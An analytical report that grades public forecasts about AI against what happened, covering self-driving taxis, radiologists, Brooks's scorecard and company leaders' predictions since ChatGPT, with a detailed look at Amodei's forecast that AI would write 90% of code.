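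AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts, and only the one about a mathematics medal had come true. Each entry has a written test and dated evidence, and two AI models check the verdicts. The ledger is a useful record of those five claims, but its 20% success rate does not apply to AI forecasts in general, because it selects the loudest ones. The list also changes, and a twelfth forecast, about AI agents earning revenue, was there on 15 August but disappeared before it was settled.

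When a forecast doesn't include a test, whoever scores it also has to supply one. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger's test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. That test fits his advice about training, but the number of working radiologists can't show whether deep learning had become better than them at the job.

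The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, avoids picking out famous claims because its writers grade every forecast they make. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and a year later the writers mark each as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial means that the general direction was right but a specific condition failed. The 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses:

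strict success rate = 33 / 69 = 48%

with half credit for partials = (33 + 6.5) / 69 = 57%

The writers grade their own forecasts, and the publisher, Air Street Capital, is a venture capital firm. Both benefit from a reputation for foresight, and an investor in AI may also benefit if people believe AI is advancing quickly. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 edition, noted that Nathan Benaich, the investor who led that edition, acknowledged unspecified conflicts of interest. However, the writers publish a reason for every verdict, so outsiders can check their grading.

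Some verdicts are generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts a hit for a 2021 forecast that a new kind of model would match the best image-recognition accuracy with ten times fewer parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The closest Google model scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had only about five times fewer parameters. The paper counts another hit because two models had made "progress in this direction". Changing both to misses would lower the strict rate only to 45%.

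How partials are counted makes more difference. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits and five were partials, so that year's success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit. One of the partials concerned opposition to data centres and its effect on the American elections of November 2026, which had not yet taken place when the State of AI Report came out on 8 October.

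The writers attribute their misses mostly to timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. This forecast would score better if it were graded by how many months late it was instead of simply marked as a miss.

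Whether 48% is a good result depends on how likely the events were. The *State of AI Report* says that most were improbable, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. But when 31 Metaculus users estimated how many of the report's eight predictions from 2020 would succeed, their median was four (*How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true*, 2020). The report later counted five. To these outsiders, then, the predictions looked about as likely as a coin flip on average. Several hits were also forecasts that little would change, such as the prediction that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The report attaches no probabilities to its forecasts (one for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027"), so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

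Small samples also add uncertainty. If forecasts were independent and equally likely to succeed, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 62%, and 33 in 69 with a rate between about 36% and 59%. These ranges overlap, so luck alone could explain the gap between the ledger and the report. The ranges don't include any error from a biased choice of forecasts.

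The Prediction Archive, a database of tens of thousands of predictions that AI has collected and graded, accounts for sample size by ranking people with the Wilson score. In its usual form, this score is the low end of a range like those above, so a person has to be accurate over many predictions to rank highly. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who was surprised to find himself in first place, reported in *The Prediction Archive* (2026) that his colleague Bryan Caplan was more accurate but had made fewer predictions. Tabarrok also warned that some of the statements the AI marks as predictions seem to be comments on current events. Such comments are probably easier to get right than forecasts, so they could raise the rank of someone who writes a lot about the news.

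A survey can avoid much of the sampling problem by fixing its questions in advance and asking everyone the same ones, so that nobody can later leave out an awkward forecast. The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did this. The choice of questions still matters, because a list made up mostly of benchmarks tests how well people predict AI's capabilities but hardly tests how well they predict its effects.

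## What did the industry promise between 2012 and 2022, and what arrived?

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. Their program's five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up. It used deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple calculating units and adjusts the connections between them until the output matches known examples. Software that could recognise objects seemed to be the part self-driving cars had lacked, and company leaders soon gave dates for when such cars would arrive, nearly all of which have now passed.

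### The self-driving forecasts

In September 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that "a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would provide most of its rides within five years (International Business Times, *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). He also predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025 (Fortune, 2016). Carmakers expected that most consumers would only be starting to buy autonomous cars by then (The Christian Science Monitor, *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*). When Zimmer made these forecasts, Lyft was testing cars with General Motors in two cities, and Uber was starting to carry passengers in Pittsburgh with a human backup (Claims Journal, *Lyft Exec Says in 5 Years Most Rides Will be in Autonomous*, 2016).

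| Forecast | Deadline | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within a number of years you can "count on one hand" | 2017 | Google's project, by then called Waymo, drove volunteers around Phoenix with a human ready to take over |
| Nissan, 2013: several affordable self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | Motorway assistance that the driver had to supervise |
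| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant attention |
| Ford, August 2016: large numbers of taxis without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | A few test cars on Lyft's network in Miami, with safety staff aboard |
| Zimmer, September 2016: most Lyft rides autonomous | 2021 | A tiny share of rides, with safety drivers |
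| Zimmer, September 2016: private car ownership nearly over in major cities | 2025 | Most households still owned a car in every large American city except New York |
| GM, November 2017: a driverless taxi service at scale in big cities | 2019 | No public service; GM's subsidiary Cruise opened one in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Musk, April 2019: "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None; Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025 |

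Brin's forecast came closest, if rides supervised by a human count. Zimmer's first forecast was far off. FreightWaves' *Lyft sees its future, and it is autonomous and B2B focused* reports that Lyft had given 100,000 paid autonomous rides since 2018, whereas the company had given more than 600 million ordinary rides in 2018 alone. Lyft later conceded that it had been "ambitious on the timing". Its replacement plan, to offer driverless cars from its partner Motional in several cities by 2023, also failed.

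The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such forecasts by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, found that none had come true, even late. He collected them as examples of hype and marks them strictly, so his count doesn't measure the whole industry's success rate. Still, most of the forecasts in the table above would fail even under lenient marking.

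### Where driverless taxis stand in late 2026

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By the end of October 2026, it operated in 15 American cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and had 4,000 cars (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It had dropped its waiting list in three of those cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, only that month (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). Californians took about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's calculation from the regulator's data (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

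Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a human supervisor aboard by late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In October Musk declared that the race against Waymo "was never a real contest". *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) traced the remark to a chart comparing Tesla's best week in Austin with Waymo's spring average there. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 driverless miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average of 3.9 million that spring.

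Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis by 2 December. That is about 0.13% of the million Musk forecast for 2020, and it took more than four times as long as he had allowed. A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in his pay package.

### Why a demonstration was far from a service

In October 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The public had to wait five more years for a driverless ride in one metropolitan area and another six for fifteen cities. One reason is statistical. If a car fails at random r times per mile, then

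chance of no failure in n miles = e^(−rn)

If a car fails at random an average of r times per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(-rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A faultless run of n miles therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than about 3/n times per mile. Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. If the car had made that trip of about 2,800 miles perfectly, it could still have had a failure rate of one every 930 miles, or about 14 a year for a typical American driver.

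Proving that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do takes far longer. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night over twelve years. Waymo's driverless total came close to that distance only in mid-2026, reaching 271.3 million miles according to Lambert. Any death raises the required mileage, and each software update changes the system being tested. Minor collision rates can be measured sooner because such collisions are common. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, its lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

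Driverless cars also fail in situations that are individually rare but happen all the time across a city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Brooks saw a smaller example outside his house, where a Waymo tried three times to get past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back.

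A company also needs permission to operate, which it can lose. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit and Cruise was not fully open about it. GM closed the service in December 2024. Waymo stopped using freeways for over two months in 2026 after safety incidents. Most of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

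The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division also contains other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear. Its taxis still need human labour. Remote staff advise them, and gig workers earn around $20 for errands such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles that quarter had no passenger aboard, which Hubbard suggests may be because the fleet is growing faster than demand.

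### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would overtake them within five years. He then added that it might take ten. The difference mattered to hospital planners, because a doctor who started training that year would have qualified in about 2021.

Within a year, results seemed to support the forecast. In 2017 a Stanford program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. In January 2020 a Google system beat six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. But in September 2021, close to Hinton's deadline, the medical journal *BMJ* published a review of AI in breast screening. Of 36 systems that researchers had compared with radiologists in large studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less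 accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. The promising results had often come from small studies, and a system that does well on one hospital's images can do worse on another's.

So the five-year forecast was wrong even about reading images, though the advice was more wrong. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Doctors were ordering more scans. One study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images; they also supervise scans, talk to other doctors and teach.

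AI has still changed radiologists' work. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, which reported its first results in 2023, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that most needed one reader instead of two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found slightly more cancers. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair reading of his forecast, but a medical school that followed his advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened a shortage of them.

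### Where progress came early

While the carmakers were choosing their dates, a computer beat a top human player at the board game Go years earlier than forecast. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a simple rule for telling who is ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one deep-learning network to propose moves and another to estimate the chance of winning, and had improved both by playing against itself.

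Language abilities also arrived earlier than expected. In 2016 researchers held a contest in which programs had to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They had designed the questions to require common sense, and the winner got 58% right, little better than guessing. Three years later a language model got 90%. By 2022 such models could write passable essays and working code, and could explain jokes, though they still invented facts.

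In 2020 another DeepMind program, AlphaFold, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said this had happened "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". These cases show that forecasts from this decade were not always too optimistic, but we can't tell from them how often AI arrives early, because people remember them for being surprising.

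### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who led MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | His date | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning emerges | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
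| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of stops | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something very close in San Francisco |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Laboratory 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
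| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

In his eighth yearly update, in January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more ahead of their dates, all as correct or safe on the "no earlier than" part, which left 19 open. However, the format favours sceptics like Brooks, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2027" comes true even if the event happens in 2060 or never. It fails only if the event happens before 2027.

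Brooks admits that Waymo's San Francisco taxi service "looks and feels like" the one he predicted no earlier than 2032. It arrived eight years before that date, so for a passenger his prediction was too slow. He won't count it because humans can step in remotely, which he wrote in January that people believed happened every few miles. Waymo's cars made one remote-assistance stop per 206 miles in the third quarter, according to California's figures. That figure may leave out advice given to a moving car, but it makes his objection look weaker.

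His forecasts for the past year were also too slow. In January he called Tesla's plan for a taxi without a steering wheel "years away from any realistic deployment", but by December such cars were in service in Austin and Dallas. In the summer he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, and it passed that number by October. With language models, he got the date right without foreseeing the technology. He may be too hard on himself over the conversational agent, because ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025.

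### What separated the early from the late

Brooks argues that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds, and that forecasters go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one. The decade's record largely supports him. AlphaGo had to win one match and AlphaFold's predictions had to match a set of known structures, but Zimmer's forecast required millions of people to change how they travel, and someone to build, insure and clean the cars.

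That can't be the whole explanation, because image-reading programs needed no new vehicles and still reached the promised accuracy late. How much error a task can tolerate also matters. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee and still won the match, and a chatbot that writes nine good paragraphs and one bad one is useful to somebody who checks its work. But a car that drives well nine times in ten is useless without a driver, and a screening program has to stay accurate on patients and machines unlike those it learned from.

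The systems that arrived early could also practice more easily. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself, each with a definite winner, and a language model can be trained by comparing every guess at the next word with text that people have written. Waymo can simulate traffic, but it discovers many rare problems only when a real car encounters them.

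## How have company leaders' forecasts since ChatGPT turned out?

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the industry's best-known forecasts have been about language models instead of cars. Most of the forecasters run companies that build the models or the chips. The LessWrong user jessicata collects such predictions every year and grades those that have come due. Much of the wording below comes from the 2025 collection.

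### Forecasts that have come due

Eight forecasts have either passed their deadline or come true before it. The last column counts months from the deadline, up to 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, on X, March 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | AI excelled at some tasks and did worse than ordinary professionals at others | At least 11 months late |
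| Sam Altman of OpenAI, in his essay *Reflections*, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Programming agents did so at Anthropic; there was much less change across the economy | On time in software |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at a think tank, March 2025: in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Anthropic passed 90% in 2026; a survey put the industry at 47% | 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic, at least 15 across the industry |
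| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, on a podcast, April 2025: in 12 to 18 months AI writes "most of the code" for some of Meta's AI projects | October 2026 | Google reached 50% of its new code in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026; Meta probably did something similar | Probably on time |
| Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025: systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | On time |
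| Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, July 2025: "world-class mathematicians" that are AI, within a year | July 2026 | The same results, by September 2026 | At most 2 months late |
| Altman, to the newspaper *Die Welt*, September 2025: in "another couple of years", discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" become very plausible | September 2027 | The same results | About 12 months early |
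| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026, "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | From January 2028 | The same results | About 15 months early |

The leaders' forecasts were most accurate on mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted what happened. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Schmidt never defined a world-class mathematician, so a lenient grader could say his forecast came true on time.

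The same results made OpenAI's own forecasts look too cautious. The company expected only very small discoveries in 2026, but the Navier–Stokes solution was not small. Altman's forecast in *Die Welt* is harder to grade, because mathematicians' failure to solve the problem for decades doesn't prove that they never could have. A strict grader would therefore leave that forecast open until September 2027.

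Some evidence of "novel insights" also came from outside mathematics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched what the weak supervisor achieved alone, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of AI agents that designed all its own experiments reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

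Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and whether they did depends on which companies count. Each Anthropic engineer's code output was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when the company's model, Claude, started running code itself instead of just suggesting it. This fits Altman's words, but Anthropic had strong reasons to use its own product. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, too little to have changed most companies' output.

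Musk didn't specify how to tell whether his forecast had come true. jessicata graded it mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. AI can now solve problems that no mathematician could, yet METR still finds that models do worse on work requiring judgement. A person smarter than everyone else would presumably be good at both.

### Forecasts still open

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
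|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence that year or "next year for sure", meaning "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Almost certain to fail |
| Amodei, at Davos, January 2026: AI may handle most or all of software engineers' work in six to 12 months | January 2027 | AI writes most of the code at some leading companies, but people still set goals and review the results |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Partly fulfilled |
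| Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, at Stanford, March 2024: in five years AI will do well on every test people can think of | March 2029 | Probably ahead of schedule |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2025: AI that can "invent their own hypotheses" is three to five years away | 2028 to 2030 | AI has solved famous problems, but people had posed them |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | No large effect on employment by October 2026, according to Todd |

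Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every computer interface that people use for digital work, reason through tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and act in the physical world through equipment. AI's progress in mathematics is an impressive start on the first of these abilities. But Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that Claude still had large gaps in judgement when choosing research and engineering goals. One reader of jessicata's list pointed out that the definition is weaker than it sounds, because prize-winning work takes years and Anthropic promised only tasks of up to several weeks.

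In the same month, Amodei told an audience, with 70 or 80% confidence, that such systems were two, three or "maybe four" years away. This moves the deadline from early 2027 to as late as March 2029. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, only the later of Anthropic's two forecasts will have been right, so any assessment of the company's record should count both.

Hassabis set a harder test than most of his rivals. He wanted AI to come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, or to discover relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, instead of proving what someone else had proposed. Anthropic's research on judgement suggests that Claude can often improve on a researcher's poor decision but is still some way from meeting that test. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude,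 which could see how each session had ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

Huang's forecast is the easiest of the six to meet, because he defined human-like intelligence as passing tests. He said other definitions could take much longer to meet. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

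Some forecasts have a date but are hard to prove wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" in 2025. His Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then. Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive before the current American president's term ends in January 2029, but definitions of AGI vary so much that he will be able to decide for himself whether he was right.

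### Gates's own dates

The deadline has passed for only one of the forecasts with dates in Gates's 2023 essay. He expected developers to largely fix two faults of language models, wrong answers in mathematics and invented facts, before March 2025.

He was right about mathematics. In September 2024, six months before his deadline, OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model solved 74% of the problems on an American olympiad qualifying exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Few people could score 74% on that exam.

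The problem of invented facts lasted longer. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model gave false answers to 37% of the short factual questions in one test. The test exaggerates the everyday error rate because its writers picked questions that earlier models got wrong. Even so, OpenAI could not call the problem largely fixed with that result. Gates's forecast deserves half a point, since he set no threshold for judging exactly when it had fully come true.

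His other dates are still ahead, the nearest being November 2028 for personal agents.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Asked on 10 March 2025 what AI would do to jobs, Amodei said that programming was one of the areas where AI was progressing fastest. He predicted that AI would write 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" write essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date. Three days later, Fore (2025) reported in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* that the change he predicted could eliminate thousands of jobs.

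He also didn't say whether he meant Anthropic's code or that of all professional programmers. The second reading is more natural, since he was discussing jobs in general. Nor did he explain how to measure AI's share. The usual measure is lines merged, meaning lines that a company accepts into its shared code. A broader count includes every useful script, even one that somebody runs once and throws away. Other possible measures are the share of programming tasks AI does and how much of the code's value it contributes.

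| Date | Whose code | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Google | About 25% | Internal code |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Lines merged |
| Mid-2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | The company's code |
| **September 2025** | | **90%** | **Amodei's deadline** |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Lines merged, an outside estimate |
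| All of 2025 | 1,149 professionals in a survey | 42% | Code that AI wrote or significantly helped with, by their own estimate |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | An engineer's statement |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, which engineers approve |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 90% | Contributions to the company's code |
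| 2026 | Developers in a survey | 47% | Code written entirely by AI |

*Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* gives the early Google and Microsoft figures. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's later figures and the 42%, and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The 47% comes from a survey by the software company JetBrains, reported in Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its September figure in its stock-market listing papers, according to 金融界's Chinese financial brief *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

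If Amodei meant Anthropic, his forecast came true 14 to 18 months after he made it, at least eight months late. If he meant the industry, it has not come true, and AI's share may be only about half of what he predicted.

Few people graded the forecast this way at the time. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, for a verdict on whether AI wrote 90% of "all code", and Claude gave the prediction an F. Both The Information and Fore had added the word "all" to the forecast, whereas the transcript has only "the code". The change is small, but it rules out the reading most favourable to Amodei.

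Amodei judged his prediction much more favorably, telling Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in October 2025 that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to check the claim. It estimated that Claude wrote about half of the merged lines of code, and that a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script would have brought Claude's share across the company closer to 90%.

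Redwood Research chose the reading most generous to Amodei and still judged the forecast wrong. It interpreted "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% that the event would happen within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42. The forecast does a little better on the pace multiplier. If Claude's share started at 3% and had reached 50% by October, it had risen 47 points instead of the 87 he expected, or slightly more than half the forecast pace. Redwood Research expected the event to take nine to 15 months in all. It probably took a little longer, so Redwood Research may also have been slightly too optimistic.

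jessicata called the forecast "false in the relevant sense", because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A commenter objected that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code, and jessicata agreed that code merged at big technology companies would be a sensible test. The two differed less over the facts than over what Amodei was trying to predict.

The official figures also depend on what Anthropic counts. The company says the "90% or more" its leaders quoted includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% for May covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. The remaining 20% includes files generated by other software. There must be many such files, because the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people had typed the remaining 20%, each would have been writing 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much by hand as before Claude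 helped, and several employees say they no longer write code at all. Claude's true share for May was therefore probably well above 80%, which makes Amodei's forecast a few months less late.

The same growth in volume makes the percentage less impressive. An engineer who still writes 100 lines a day and has AI add 900 lines of minor tools has reached 90% without handing over any of the old work. Anthropic's output per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, but nobody thinks its engineers became 45 times as productive.

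Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes a share p of an engineer's time and AI reduces that time to nothing, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

If AI reduced the time spent writing code to zero, an engineer who spends 40% of the day on it would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI increased output about fourfold, though the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower. By then Claude was also running experiments and finding faults, so it saved time on more than writing code.

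Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" by March 2026. That January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that he had not edited a line by hand for over two months and that the share across the company was "pretty much 100%". The merged-line figure four months later was lower, but Cherny may have been using the broader count.

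### The six-to-18-month rule

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 would have "done pretty well". To apply his rule to other periods, divide the actual wait by the forecast wait:

stretch = months until it happened / months forecast

The rule holds if the stretch is between 1 and 3.

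| Forecast | Months forecast | Months taken | Stretch | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: more significant discoveries | 26 | 10 | 0.4 | No, they came sooner |
| Altman: discoveries beyond human ability | 24 | 12 | 0.5 | No, they came sooner |
| Altman: novel insights in 2026 | Up to 18 | At most 15 | Under 1 | Nearly: on time |
| Altman: agents in the workforce, at Anthropic | Up to 12 | About 10 | Under 1 | Nearly: on time |
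| Schmidt: AI mathematicians | 12 | At most 14 | Up to 1.2 | Yes |
| Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's code | 6 | 14 to 18 | 2.3 to 3 | Yes, narrowly |
| Amodei: 90% of the industry's code | 6 | 21 so far | At least 3.5 | No |
| Musk: smarter than any single human | 21 | 33 so far | At least 1.5 | Undecided until 2029 |

The rule fits the forecasts about mathematics and Anthropic's code well, but it is too pessimistic about scientific discovery. It fails for code across the whole industry, which may be the most natural reading of Amodei's words. Even for Anthropic's code, it holds only if the stretch is measured against the end of his range. Measured against the middle, 4.5 months, the stretch is between 3.1 and 4.

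Todd stated the rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on forecasts that had not yet come due when he stated it. Musk's superintelligence forecast and Amodei's Davos forecast would be good tests, because both come due within two months. The rule is less useful for longer-range forecasts. It turns a forecast of six months into a one-year window, but it turns Amodei's "two to four years" for powerful AI into two to 12 years, a window from 2027 to 2037.

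The rule would also have failed in the previous decade, when Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis proved wrong. It may work mainly for software that a company can build and use itself.

jessicata had reached almost the opposite conclusion from Todd about ten months earlier, finding that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. Both can be right. jessicata asked whether things had happened by the end of the year and included excitable posts by little-known users, one of whom expected an AI agent to replace half of all office jobs within six months. Todd compared whole groups of forecasters and had most of 2026 to go on, by which time the mathematics results had arrived. Forecasts of short waits can look foolish at the deadline and reasonable a year later.

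### Why leaders' dates tend to be early

Critics most often cite money as the explanation. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really*, that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. In his reading, its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Investors are more likely to fund such a plan if they think the technology will arrive soon.

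Amodei's later claims about code are the best evidence of a commercial motive. He called the forecast "absolutely true" when AI was writing around half of merged lines, and Redwood Research noted that he had an incentive both to seem right and to make progress seem fast. Anthropic's more formal publications gave lower or more carefully defined numbers than its leaders did in conversation. Part of the difference comes from counting scripts, so it isn't proof of exaggeration. Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI promised only "very small discoveries" for 2026, since a company trying to impress investors would have promised more.

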